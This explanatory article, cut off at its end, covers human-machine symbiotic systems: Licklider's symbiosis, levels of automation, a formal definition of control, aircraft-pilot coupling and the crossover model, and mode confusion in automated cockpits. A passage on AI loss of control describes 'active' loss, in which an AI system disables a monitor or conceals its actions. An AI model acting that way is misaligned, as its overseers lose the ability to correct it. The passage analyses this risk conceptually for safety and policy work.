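# Human-machine symbiotic systems: how they behave and how people lose control of them

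## Treating a person and a machine as one system

A human-machine symbiotic system is a person or group and a machine linked so closely that each continually affects what the other does next. A pilot and a flight computer can form one, as can a programmer and a group of AI agents that write and test code. Engineers and psychologists have studied such systems since the mid-twentieth century. A good understanding of the person and the machine separately is often not enough to predict what they will do together, and the person in charge can lose control of the outcome even when no part has broken.

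A remote-control arm on the seabed is a simple example of the coupling. By the 1970s engineers had built arms that copy the movements of a handle on the surface. When the operator pushes the handle, the arm pushes too, and when the arm meets a rock, motors in the handle press back against the operator's hand. When the operator eases off, the arm follows, and the force on the hand changes again. The hand's movements therefore depend on what the arm touched a moment earlier. The operator of a machine is the person responsible for what it does, whether they steer it, as here, supervise it, or only approve its actions.

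### Licklider's symbiosis

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider brought the word "symbiosis" from biology into computing. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) begins with the fig tree, which only one species of insect pollinates. The insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food. Biologists call this living together of two unlike organisms symbiosis. (Whether such a pair counts as one individual is a separate question, with its own tests.) Licklider hoped people and computers would form a similar partnership, but acknowledged that no example existed yet.

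He wanted computers to help while a person is still working out what the problem is, and in situations that move too fast for the methods of the day. He gives the example of a commander who tries to direct a battle by computer. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, and produces a sheet of paper 20 feet long, but by then the battle is over. The calculation took under a minute, but the loop delay, meaning the time between a change in the situation and the effect of the response to it, was about a week.

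Licklider had modest evidence for his division of labour. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log what he did in the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, converting other people's measurements into comparable form and plotting graphs. He admitted that one man observing himself is a poor sample, but the results suggested a way to split the work. People set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer does the routine work in between, such as turning a hypothesis into a model and running the model against data. People also handle the very unlikely situations for which the computer has no routine.

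He qualified this by saying that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and that in many operations the contributions of person and machine would blend so completely that an analyst could hardly separate them.

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from three other arrangements. In the first, which an earlier writer had called "mechanically extended man", the person supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine is a tool that only extends an arm or an eye. In the second, engineers meant to automate a system fully and could not, so people stay on to do the leftover jobs and are there "more to help than to be helped". In the third, the machine thinks alone. Licklider conceded that such machines would probably prevail eventually, and he treated symbiosis as an interim that might last 10 years or 500.

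By his standard, the copying arm on the seabed is still a tool, since the operator initiates every action. The definition at the start of this section is wider and includes the arm, because tight coupling can cause trouble within seconds even when the machine has no initiative.

### Feedback, and who closes the loop

Licklider noticed that people give computers step-by-step instructions but give each other goals. A traveller going from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, sets out without every turn written down and keeps reducing the distance that remains. Licklider adapted this example from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things). In the same year as Licklider's paper, Wiener warned that machines might act too fast for the people meant to correct them.

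The traveller is running a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and acting. Feedback makes this cycle a loop because the result of each action informs the next decision. Without feedback, a small error in the first mile would never be corrected.

With the copying arm, the operator closes every control loop by hand. A computer can take over some of this work. To take a nut off a bolt, for example, the operator guides the arm to the nut and stores a short program. The arm grips with a set force, turns half a circle and pulls back slightly. If the pull meets more than a certain resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm moves back, lets go and starts again. If the resistance is lower, the program treats the nut as free and returns control of the arm to the operator.

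There are now two loops, a fast one through the force sensor and the computer, and a slow one through the operator, who chose the task, watches the display and can take the handle at any time. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a machine runs the process and a person sets its goals, watches and intervenes. An operator who intervenes can't steer immediately, because the arm has moved while the handle has stayed where the operator left it, and the two positions have to be reconciled first.

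The undersea work also produced the best-known scale for how a person and a computer divide decisions. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation. At level one, the person makes every decision. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time. At level seven, it acts and then informs the person, and at level ten it decides and acts without giving the person any say. The effect of the operator's silence reverses between levels five and six, so a machine that would wait for a sleeping operator's approval at level five would go ahead at level six.

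Few real machines fit a single number, though. The nut program rates high on the scale for turning and pulling, but at the very bottom for choosing which nut to remove. Later researchers therefore rated four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The scale still describes designs better than it predicts how people will perform with them. In a reply to another researcher on levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that they had found human-factors models of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control.

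### Why the pair became the unit of study

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods thought it was wrong to start from a scale of who decides, which assumes that one can list the decisions and assign each to the person or the machine. In a 1983 paper, republished in 1999 as *Cognitive systems engineering*, they objected that research on man-machine systems had worked mainly at the physical and physiological level. Research at that level can show whether an operator can reach a lever or read a dial, but it does little to explain why an operator who reads every dial correctly still draws the wrong conclusion about the plant.

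Their alternative was the joint cognitive system. In *Understanding Cognitive Work*, Sanderson (2017) explains that a cognitive system is anything capable of "anti-entropic" behaviour, meaning roughly that it can create or keep order where there would otherwise be disorder. A person is a cognitive system, and an intelligent device may be one too. A joint cognitive system is a cognitive system combined with at least one other, or with the objects and rules it uses in its work. Two pilots, an autopilot and a paper checklist make one joint cognitive system, and so does a single pilot with the checklist.

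Woods described cognitive work as the interplay of agents, artefacts and the external world, and argued that it must be studied as a whole because nobody can understand it by examining each part alone and adding up the results. Operators look for different things when the display changes, and they use the same display differently when their workload changes. An experiment on students with a simplified panel may therefore reveal very little about a control room. Sanderson concludes that the data must come from qualified people who face authentic demands with representative tools. *A socio technical analysis of functional properties* applies this approach to the cockpit of a DC-9 airliner and follows how information changes form there during one phase of flight.

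Studies of this kind are expensive, and each is tied to its setting, so researchers redescribe what they saw in steadily more general terms. Sanderson gives the example of a study in which anaesthetists filled syringes and laid them out in order before an operation. In the ward's everyday terms, this is tidiness. More generally, it is a way of leaving oneself reminders and shifting work out of the busy period. At the most general level, it is what experienced people in many trades do to make their later responses simpler. Researchers can then test whether the general statement holds in a power station.

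The approach also slightly corrects Licklider. Hollnagel and Woods distrusted lists like his that separate human jobs from computer jobs, but their starting point is close to his remark that the contributions would blend. Treating the pair as one system still leaves open whether the operator wants the result, since the pair may perform very well and produce something the person never wanted.

### What it means to be in control

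Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control to AI seldom define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone wants. It must not be certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise, and success must not depend on luck, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning.

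The definition separates whoever sets the goal, which Chin and colleagues call the entity, from the system that the entity uses to reach it. They write the relation as a function that takes a goal *g* and a system *s*:

f(g, s) ∈ {yes, no}

The function *f(g, s)* has the value "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* has a high chance of achieving it. An entity controls a goal *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f(g, s)* = yes. It is in control without qualification if it only ever picks pairs of goals and systems for which the value is "yes". A system can still fail when the value is "yes", and an entity can control a goal without controlling every sub-goal.

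Four requirements follow, and the seabed operator can illustrate them all. The operator's goal might be to remove a panel, held on by eight nuts, from a sunken aircraft before the tide turns.

The operator must be able to set goals and change them. If one nut has rusted solid, it may make more sense to cut the panel or leave it for another dive. An operator whose instructions allow only "remove all eight nuts" will keep working on the rusted one until the tide ends the dive.

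The system also needs a working control loop. The camera and force sensor provide the sensing, the operator and the program divide the decisions between them, and the arm acts. When silt clouds the water, the loop fails at its first step, sensing, even though the arm is as strong as before and the goal is just as reasonable.

Requisite variety is the range of responses a controller needs to hold an outcome steady against a given range of disturbances. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby derived the idea formally. Chin and colleagues give the example of a heater that is too weak for a blizzard at any thermostat setting. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation. A robot arm may carry a cutting tool that its software never lets it use, so the tool is no help with a rusted bolt.

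Finally, each sub-goal must serve the goal above it. The nut program ends when a pull meets little resistance, which normally means that the nut has come off. But if the grip has slipped, the program can also end, return the arm and treat the nut as free while it is still on the bolt. This can happen without the machine having purposes of its own or any component malfunctioning, because the program's test can be met when the goal has not been. If the operator trusts the result, they will start the next step of the plan believing that the nut is off.

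The requirements can conflict. Rules that keep a subordinate part aligned usually limit what it can do, so tighter alignment tends to reduce variety. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company rarely wants to give its drivers unlimited discretion, because the freedom that might make them more flexible also makes it easier for them to depart from the company's goals.

The same company shows that control depends on who holds it and at what level. The company does not control how a driver brakes or lifts out a parcel, and does not need to as long as the parcels arrive on time. The driver controls the braking but has no say in the company's strategy. On the seabed, the operator may lose control of the arm when a joint jams, while the firm that hired the ship keeps control of the salvage because it has a second vehicle on deck. Any claim that people lost control therefore needs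 to specify which people and what they lost control of.

Some social theorists would reject this approach. Watson and Brezovec hold that nobody outside a complex social system can command it, only disturb it and see how it responds. Chin and colleagues reply that observing how a system behaves and then shaping the conditions under which it operates is control in their sense, if it reliably brings about what one wanted. That seems right, and it matches how a company steers its drivers through bonuses and schedules.

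A more awkward problem is that Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what "plausible" and "reliable" mean. This works when the result is easy to check, as when an engineer promises that equipment will run 95 per cent of the time. But if a government promises popular policies, two fair observers may disagree on whether it has lost control or merely had a bad year.

### Losing control of an AI system, and losing it through one

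Most writing on AI uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people fail to restrain the AI. Chin and colleagues quote Somani and colleagues (2025), who define it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, defines it more narrowly still, as scenarios in which one or more such systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

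These definitions concern control of the machine, whereas Chin and colleagues are concerned with control of what people care about. People can have either kind of control without the other. If forgers swamp a court with AI-generated evidence, the court loses some of its ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system has escaped its users' control or gained power over the judges. Conversely, people might keep control of the things they need without directing every AI system around them.

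*AI Loss of Control Incident Management (2026)* adopts the 2026 report's narrow definition because it confines emergency planning to catastrophic and existential cases, which need different treatment from ordinary failures. Chin and colleagues' definition, which also counts a lorry driver's heart attack as a loss of control, would be of little use to a response team.

Lawmakers have started to use the term "loss of control". *The Loss of Control Playbook (2025)* notes that California's Senate Bill 53 counts it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk. The playbook found no common definition clear enough to act on, either in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, so it proposes grading cases by how severe they are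 and how hard they are to end. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI (2026)* summarizes the grades: "deviation" is mild and brief, "bounded" loss is severe but possible to end, and "strict" loss is severe and persistent.

Loss of control can also be divided into active and passive forms. In the active form, the AI system undermines human control, for instance by disabling a monitor or concealing what it has done. The 2026 report names three conditions for this: the system has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them this way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. In the passive form, people stop exercising control. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described people handing important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast to allow or encourage meaningful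 oversight. Competition adds to the pressure to give up oversight, since a firm that checks every decision may lose to one that does not.

The 2026 report devotes its main discussion of loss of control to active loss. It mentions passive loss in a footnote, as over-reliance that follows from broad adoption, and takes up some of the same concerns in a later section on human autonomy. That split makes sense for a survey of what AI systems might do, but for a study of human-machine pairs it puts much of the relevant evidence in the wrong chapter, because most of the experience of people losing control of machines comes from aircraft and industrial plants that had no tendency to undermine anyone.

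Many cases also fall outside both categories. An operator whose program has treated a gripped nut as a free one has lost the ability to get the panel off, perhaps for a minute and perhaps for the whole dive. Under the definition by Chin and colleagues, that counts as a loss of control, even though the machine is not resisting oversight and the operator is still overseeing it and may be watching the display closely.

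## How a pilot and an aircraft can become unstable together

Watching closely does not help when the operator's own corrections sustain the instability. In January 1960 an early version of the T-38, an American jet trainer, began a small, rapid pitching motion. The automatic system meant to steady the aircraft was causing the motion, and the pilot was putting no force on the stick. He switched the system off and took the stick to steady the nose himself. Within a cycle or so the aircraft was swinging between plus and minus 5 g, and the swings grew to 8 g, close to its design limits. The National Research Council's *Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Problems* (1997) reproduces the flight recording, in which the motion ends when the pilot stops trying to control it.

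Pilots have met milder versions of this instability since the Wright brothers. To explain it, engineers needed to describe the pilot in the same mathematical terms as the aircraft. This proved possible because people follow a regular pattern when they adapt their steering to whatever they are steering. For a long time it had looked hopeless, and two aeronautical researchers argued before the Second World War that this adaptability made a mathematical treatment almost impossible.

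### How people adapt to what they steer

During the Second World War, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin measured how gunners aimed a power-driven gun, hoping to find a roughly linear relation between the error they saw and how they moved their hands. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) brings together the next three decades of measurements, many of them from Duane McRuer's group.

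In the basic experiment, an operator watches a cathode-ray tube and holds a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. A random-looking signal keeps driving the display away from a reference line, and the operator tries to bring it back. The display shows only the error, which is the gap between where the simulated vehicle should be and where it is. An analogue computer simulates the vehicle, so the experimenters can change the vehicle without changing the task.

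McRuer and Krendel worked through six vehicles. A professional instructor pilot steered five of them and a relatively untrained non-pilot steered the other. Three show the pattern:

| What the stick sets | How the operator moved the stick | Operator's delay |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's position | In proportion to the accumulated error | 0.18 s |
| The vehicle's speed | In proportion to the error | 0.14 s |
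| The vehicle's acceleration | In proportion to how fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |

The speed case resembles steering a car at moderate speed, where the wheel sets how fast the heading changes. In this case, the trace of the pilot's hand looked like a scaled copy of the error trace, shifted slightly later. The acceleration case resembles turning a spacecraft that has no damping, which keeps rotating after the stick returns to the centre. The pilot had to anticipate, which took him extra time.

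In each case the operator adapted to the vehicle so that the two together behaved the same way. Operators steering a position-controlled vehicle moved the control in proportion to the accumulated error, while those steering a speed-controlled vehicle moved it in proportion to the current error. Either way, the vehicle moved back towards the line at a speed proportional to the error, after a delay. Some of the hand movement did not fit any such rule. McRuer and Krendel called this part the "remnant" and treated it as noise that the operator adds.

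Pilots need practice to adapt to an aircraft. Test pilots recorded 15 oscillation incidents in Saab's J-35 fighter in 1960, and in seven of them the pilot was flying the aircraft for the first time. Such oscillations usually disappear as the pilot learns the aircraft, though an operator who is out of practice can make an industrial process oscillate in much the same way.

### The crossover model

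McRuer and Krendel wrote the common pattern as one equation, the crossover model:

Yp(jω) · Yc(jω) ≈ ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

One can treat an irregular error signal as a sum of smooth swings, some slow and some fast. The symbols describe what happens to one of those swings as it passes through the person and the vehicle:

- ω is the frequency of the swing in radians per second. A full cycle is 2π radians.
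- Yp describes the pilot, from eye to hand: how much larger or smaller the swing becomes and how much later.
- Yc describes the vehicle in the same way, from the stick to the resulting movement.
- j is the square root of −1. Engineers use complex numbers here because one such number can hold both a change in size and a change in timing.
- τ is the loop delay. Most of it is the time the person needs to see, decide and move, and any lag in the controls adds to it.
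- e is the base of natural logarithms, and the factor e^(−jωτ) makes the swing later by τ without changing its size.
- ωc is the crossover frequency, at which a swing comes out of the person and the vehicle the same size as it went in.

The vehicle closely follows swings much slower than ωc, because the feedback is strong at those frequencies, but the feedback has almost no effect on much faster swings. The model needs to be accurate only near ωc, because the loop's behavior there determines whether it is stable. An operator who makes a larger movement for the same error has a higher gain, which raises ωc in proportion.

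The stability limit follows in a few lines. The size of the right-hand side is ωc/ω, which equals 1 when ω = ωc. Dividing by j makes the swing a quarter of a cycle late, or π/2 radians, and the delay adds ωτ. At the crossover frequency the total lag is therefore π/2 + ωcτ. A correction should oppose the error, but if it arrives half a cycle late (π radians), the error has already reversed and the correction pushes it further the wrong way. The phase margin is the distance left before that point:

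phase margin = π − (π/2 + ωcτ) = π/2 − ωcτ

The loop is stable as long as this is positive, so ωcτ has to stay below π/2, or about 1.57. Suppose the operator corrects hard enough to put ωc at 3 radians per second:

| Loop delay τ | ωcτ | Phase margin | Room to correct harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 s | 0.90 | about 38° | 75 per cent |
| 0.50 s | 1.50 | about 4° | 5 per cent |
| 0.55 s | 1.65 | about −5° | none; already unstable |

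The loop becomes unstable at a delay of about 0.52 seconds, so an extra quarter of a second makes the swings grow in a loop that was comfortably stable. Trained operators normally stay well within this limit. For the speed-controlled vehicle, McRuer and Krendel give a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds, which leaves a phase margin of about 41 degrees. For the acceleration-controlled vehicle, they give 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds, which leaves about 29 degrees.

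When an aircraft responds late, correcting harder makes things worse. Suppose a pilot sees the nose a little high, and any correction takes half a second to show. The pilot pushes, sees no change, and pushes more. When the nose finally drops, the last half second of extra pushing has yet to take effect, so the nose drops past level. The pilot then pulls, harder than before because the error is larger, and the nose overshoots in the other direction. A gentle correction would have arrived just as late, but it would have been too small to carry the nose far past level. At the stability limit, each full swing lasts four times the delay, or two seconds in this example.

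Pilots have a good reason to correct hard all the same. When the disturbances are slow compared with the crossover frequency, McRuer and Krendel show that the average squared error is roughly

⅓ · (ωi/ωc)² × the variance of the input signal

where ωi is the highest frequency in the input. Doubling ωc therefore halves the typical error. A pilot who needs more precision has to raise ωc and give up some of the margin to get it, which is why this kind of instability shows up in refuelling and landing and rarely in cruise.

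### What the 1997 study found

By the 1990s several new military and civil aircraft had oscillated in testing, and NASA asked the US National Research Council to study the problem. The resulting study, *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), defines unfavourable aircraft-pilot coupling as rare, unexpected and unintended movements of an aircraft caused by anomalous interactions between the aircraft and the pilot. Most known cases are oscillations, but the definition also covers cases where the aircraft departs from the pilot's intended path without oscillating.

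The committee dropped the usual name, "pilot-induced oscillation", because it blames the pilot, and argued that most severe events come from deficiencies in the design. Someone who studies a flight recording afterwards can often find a series of actions that would have saved the aircraft, but a pilot usually can't find and carry them out in the seconds available. The claim about design deficiencies was the committee's judgement, not a count of cases, though it fits the mathematics, in which neither Yp nor Yc is unstable "by itself" and stability depends on their product.

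The second chapter, *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997), sorts the oscillations into three categories. In Category I the aircraft responds roughly linearly, so twice the stick movement gives twice the response. The crossover model applies almost unchanged, and the main causes are too much lag and an aircraft that is too sensitive or too sluggish. In one flight test, a helicopter pilot had to hover in position beside a moving vehicle. With only the helicopter's own delay of 90 milliseconds, the pilot managed with some wobble. When the experimenters added 100 milliseconds, the helicopter showed a clear tendency to oscillate, and the pilot's rating went from 5 to 7, where higher is worse. The Council did not attribute all of this to the delay, since the helicopter's motion may also have been shaking the pilot's arm and the stick.

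Category II adds a limit on how far or how fast the control surfaces can move. An actuator, the device that moves a surface, can turn it only so many degrees per second. It follows small commands almost immediately, but larger ones keep it running at full speed, and the surface may still be moving up after the stick has moved down. The lag then depends on the speed limit and on the size and frequency of the command. It can appear suddenly, because a small increase in stick movement is enough to turn a harmless condition into a severe one. In the model, τ jumps while the pilot is making a correction.

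Some older hydraulic controls stiffened when the actuator reached its maximum speed, so the pilot could feel the limit. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, electrical signals connect the stick to the actuators, and the pilot may feel nothing. In 1993, the pilot of a JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, rolled sharply to level the wings during a display over Stockholm. The control surfaces reached their limits, and the effective delay between stick movement and pitch response rose from under 100 milliseconds to about 800. By the formula above, a delay of 0.8 seconds makes a loop unstable at any crossover frequency above about 2 radians per second, even if the pilot reacts instantly. The Gripen pitched up, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. The Council classifies the ending as a departure rather than an oscillation, so the formula is only a rough guide to it.

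Category III covers more complicated changes, in which the aircraft or the pilot switches from one pattern of behaviour to another. For example, flight-control software may change its rules when the wheels touch the ground. The pilot has adapted to how the aircraft behaved before the switch, and for a few moments keeps flying it as if nothing had changed.

Severe events usually need a trigger as well as a flaw. The trigger can be a gust, a fright that makes the pilot correct harder, or a mechanical fault as small as a loose seat, which changes the accelerations the pilot feels. The 1997 study describes severe coupling as the combination of a demanding task, an aircraft with less than ideal responses, and a trigger. This helps explain how the same aircraft can make hundreds of good landings before a bad one.

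### The YF-22 at Edwards, April 1992

The YF-22 was the prototype of the F-22 fighter. It had thrust-vectoring nozzles, which tilted the engine exhaust to help the tail surfaces raise or lower the nose. On 25 April 1992, one was returning to Edwards Air Force Base in California after a test flight, with a photo session planned over the runway. The pilot made a low approach, added power, raised the landing gear and climbed away without trouble. On his second pass, he used the afterburners as he began to climb.

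The pilot raised the gear at about 40 feet, and the nose began to pitch up and down. According to flight data given by the National Research Council, each cycle took about 1.5 seconds, with the nose rising at up to 17 degrees per second and falling at up to 26. The horizontal tail swung about 20 degrees each way at its maximum speed of 60 degrees per second. A full sweep there and back covers 80 degrees and takes at least 1.3 seconds, so the tail was moving at full speed for nearly all of each cycle. The nozzles had also reached their maximum speed and lagged about a tenth of a second behind the tail. After four or five oscillations, the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot got out safely once it had stopped, but the aircraft was beyond repair.

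Investigators found no malfunction, although the pilot at first thought that something had failed. Raising the gear had made the software change how much pitch response it commanded for a given stick movement. With thrust vectoring on, the new setting was far more sensitive than anyone had intended for slow flight near the ground, because the designers had tuned it for recovering from steep nose-up attitudes at high altitude. Small stick movements could now make the tail move at close to its maximum speed.

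A change in sensitivity can quickly use up a pilot's stability margin. Many fly-by-wire aircraft respond gently when the stick is near the centre and more strongly further out. The Council works through a typical case in which the response becomes three times as steep beyond a certain point, called the bend. A stick movement that reaches one-third further than the bend then produces one and a half times as much response per degree as a movement that stays inside it. Pilots who are tracking hard typically operate within about that factor of instability, so the bend alone can start an oscillation. In the YF-22, raising the landing gear produced a comparable jump in sensitivity, and the limit on how fast the tail could move then added lag.

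The test team had also broken a rule by leaving thrust vectoring on at low altitude. The procedures required the crew to turn it off there because nobody had designed or analysed the control laws for low, slow flight with it on. The accident is therefore a less pure example of a pilot and an aircraft becoming unstable together than it might seem from the mathematics. But the rule included no warning about what would happen if the pilot raised the gear, and his first pass, which he flew without afterburners, had not prepared him for the second.

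### Why testing missed it

Flight testers traditionally approach danger in small steps, which works when trouble builds up gradually. The US Navy used this method to test the F-14 fighter's backup control system, which could move the tail at only 10 degrees per second instead of 35. The testers knew the slower tail might cause an oscillation during refuelling, when the pilot pushes a probe into a basket trailing behind a tanker. They closed in gradually, and the aircraft handled very well up to about 5 feet from the basket. When the probe made contact, the F-14 began to pitch violently. It was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees by the time the probe came free.

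Recordings from a later flight with a similar event showed why the small steps had revealed nothing. Although the distance had shrunk gradually, the pilot's gain jumped in the last two or three feet, when he stopped flying formation on the tanker's fuselage and began aiming at the basket. He then had to control the aircraft to within inches instead of feet, and his stick movements tripled in size.

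Simulators did not reliably help either. The YF-22 investigators could not reproduce the accident with pilots in simulators. *Precluding Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Events* (1997), the Council's chapter on prevention, notes that ground simulators lack the feel of acceleration and that it is hard to make pilots feel any urgency in them. Test pilots also adapt quickly and may compensate for a flaw without noticing. The first five Boeing 777 test pilots had no difficulty landing, but on the thirty-fifth landing the aircraft pitched up and down after touchdown until the other pilot intervened and the nose wheel reached the ground.

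Some warnings did appear, but managers or designers dismissed them because the task that produced them seemed unlike normal flying. The Council replied that "A pilot would never do that" is no reason to leave a series of commands out of the tests. It wanted designers to assume an aircraft was susceptible until they had shown otherwise.

Information about the problem also spread poorly once aircraft were in service. In April 1995, a Northwest Airlines A320 rolled about 15 degrees from side to side for half a minute while approaching Washington. The pilot reported that the aircraft had rolled 30 degrees without a command, but the flight recorder showed that the control surfaces had worked normally and that he had made 12 large, rapid sidestick movements. Airbus already knew of about ten similar incidents and had written a software change, but the authorities had not made it compulsory and Northwest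 had not installed it. The crew had also not heard about the flap setting that Airbus recommended in gusty weather. The Council could not say how common such events were in service, because airlines did not have to report them and recorders often captured too little data.

### Remedies and what they cost

Cutting the delay is the most direct remedy, since every tenth of a second removed gives the pilot more room to correct. But much of the delay τ comes from the pilot, and designers can reduce only the rest. They also sometimes add delay to solve other problems. Engineers stopped 3-hertz oscillations in the Boeing 777 and the CH-53E helicopter by filtering the pilot's commands so that they no longer made the structure bend back and forth, but such a filter slightly delays the response. Lighter structures vibrate at lower frequencies, so the filter has to work closer to the frequencies the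 pilot uses, and the Council expected the method to eventually stop working.

For speed-limited actuators, the Council preferred designs that keep commands within what the actuator can do. Where that isn't possible, software can reshape the command so that the surface reverses when the stick does, with little extra lag. Saab developed such a scheme for the Gripen. It restores the timing but doesn't make the actuator faster, so a pilot who needs the full movement immediately still won't get it. Designers also cap integrators, the parts of the software that add up the command over time. Otherwise, an integrator can keep adding after the surface has reached its limit, and it then has to unwind the excess before the surface can respond to a reversed stick.

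Saab also devised a test for delays that build up in this way. The tester moves the stick to one stop, holds it there, moves it to the opposite stop, and repeats this while adding roll commands, to see whether the aircraft stays controllable. Pilots would not normally fly this way, but the test proved effective for the kind of build-up that had affected the Gripen.

Lower gain can come from the aircraft or from the pilot. After a C-17 transport rocked from side to side close to the ground in 1993, engineers made its roll control less sensitive and removed unnecessary filters. Airbus reduced the A320's response to sideways stick movements, and operators reported no further trouble. But McRuer's results suggest a limit to this approach. Pilots adapt to a less responsive aircraft by moving the stick further, so with practice they may restore the original crossover frequency. Reduced sensitivity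 probably helps most just after a trigger, before the pilot has adapted.

Asking the pilot to correct less is easier and sometimes works completely, as it did in the T-38. But a pilot at 40 feet can't safely let go of the stick and wait, and a pilot in the middle of an oscillation often doesn't realise that their own inputs are sustaining it. Many feel disconnected from the aircraft just when they are most tightly coupled to it. The Council recommended letting test pilots and engineers experience such events in an aircraft that can imitate bad handling, so they would recognise the feeling.

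### Where the model stops applying

The crossover model describes a practised person who gives full attention to one error, corrects it continuously and can't predict what it will do next. If the input becomes regular, people start to anticipate it, and McRuer and Krendel need a different model. Even in flying, pilots carry out most tasks with practised, separate commands suited to the manoeuvre. Only a few tasks, such as refuelling and precise landing, need the tight, continuous correction that can make the coupling between pilot and aircraft dangerous.

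The π/2 limit applies even less to planning and approving. An operator who approves a machine's plan makes one decision, may see the result an hour later, and may have changed the goal by then. Without continuous correction, there is no gain to measure, and so no crossover frequency or phase margin. Delay can still do harm, as it does to people who supervise software or markets, but they can't use the π/2 limit to work out how much delay is safe.

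## When the operator misreads what the machine is doing

An operator who supervises a machine acts on it less often than a pilot steering towards a refuelling basket, so each action depends more on knowing what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The operator's process model is their picture of the state of what they control and how it will respond. Analysts using STAMP, an accident analysis method, look for flaws in this model. An automation surprise occurs when the machine does not behave as the operator's process model predicts. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another.

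Much of the evidence comes from airliners, where flight recorders let investigators compare what the machine was doing with what the crew said and did.

### How the picture and the machine come apart

In early automated systems, only the operator could change the mode. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how this changed with the flight management system, the computer that flies an airliner along a route the pilots type in. It offers at least five ways of changing altitude. It switches modes when a pilot presses a button, but also when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or strays from a safe speed. If a pilot asks for too steep a climb, the airspeed falls and the system reverts to a mode that protects airspeed. The aircraft may then climb at a very different rate even though nobody has touched the controls.

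The same action can also have different effects at different moments. In 1990, an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after its pilot selected a lower altitude. The aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude and had begun to level off. Selecting a new altitude during that phase also switches the system to "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft holds its speed by pitching down. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover. Pilots could also enter open descent by pulling either of two knobs, so a pilot who knew those methods might still not expect this one.

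A display can show a setting correctly without showing its consequence. In one airliner, pilots set the descent in a single window as either a vertical speed or an angle, depending on the mode. Sarter and Woods point out that 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost the same in that window. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who misreads the mode could come down four times as fast as intended.

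Automation can also act on data that the operator can't see. The operator may then know the mode and the setting but still be unable to predict what the machine will do, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What pilots knew about their flight computers

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. They asked the pilots to describe specific occasions when the flight management system had surprised them. Thirty-eight reports concerned how the system calculates and flies a vertical path, and 28 described mode changes that nobody had commanded. The reports helped the researchers decide what to investigate, but they can't show how common such surprises were, because only 15 per cent of the pilots responded and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply.

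They then built a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around those trouble spots. Twenty airline pilots flew it. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor took the other seat, and an observer asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

Most of the 20 pilots handled routine tasks well. Fewer than six had difficulty changing a route or setting up a holding pattern, for instance. They did much worse with rare situations. When asked how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers. If left connected below 64 knots, it pushes the levers back towards takeoff power after the pilot pulls them to idle. Only five pilots could name both of the main mode indications that appear during the takeoff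 roll. Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams, and another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked.

The researchers also switched off the radio signal that guides the descent, which made its symbols disappear from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display.

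One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that many pilots overestimated their understanding because they could get by with a few familiar modes and rarely met a situation that exposed what they didn't know.

The study's pilots were volunteers, and the researchers designed the flight to test known weaknesses, so the percentages do not measure how often such gaps cause trouble in service. In the takeoff question, the pilots only described what they would do. Some said later that they could have held the levers back by hand, which would have worked if they had thought of it in time.

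### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall at San Francisco airport, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its official report on the crash, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, in 2014.

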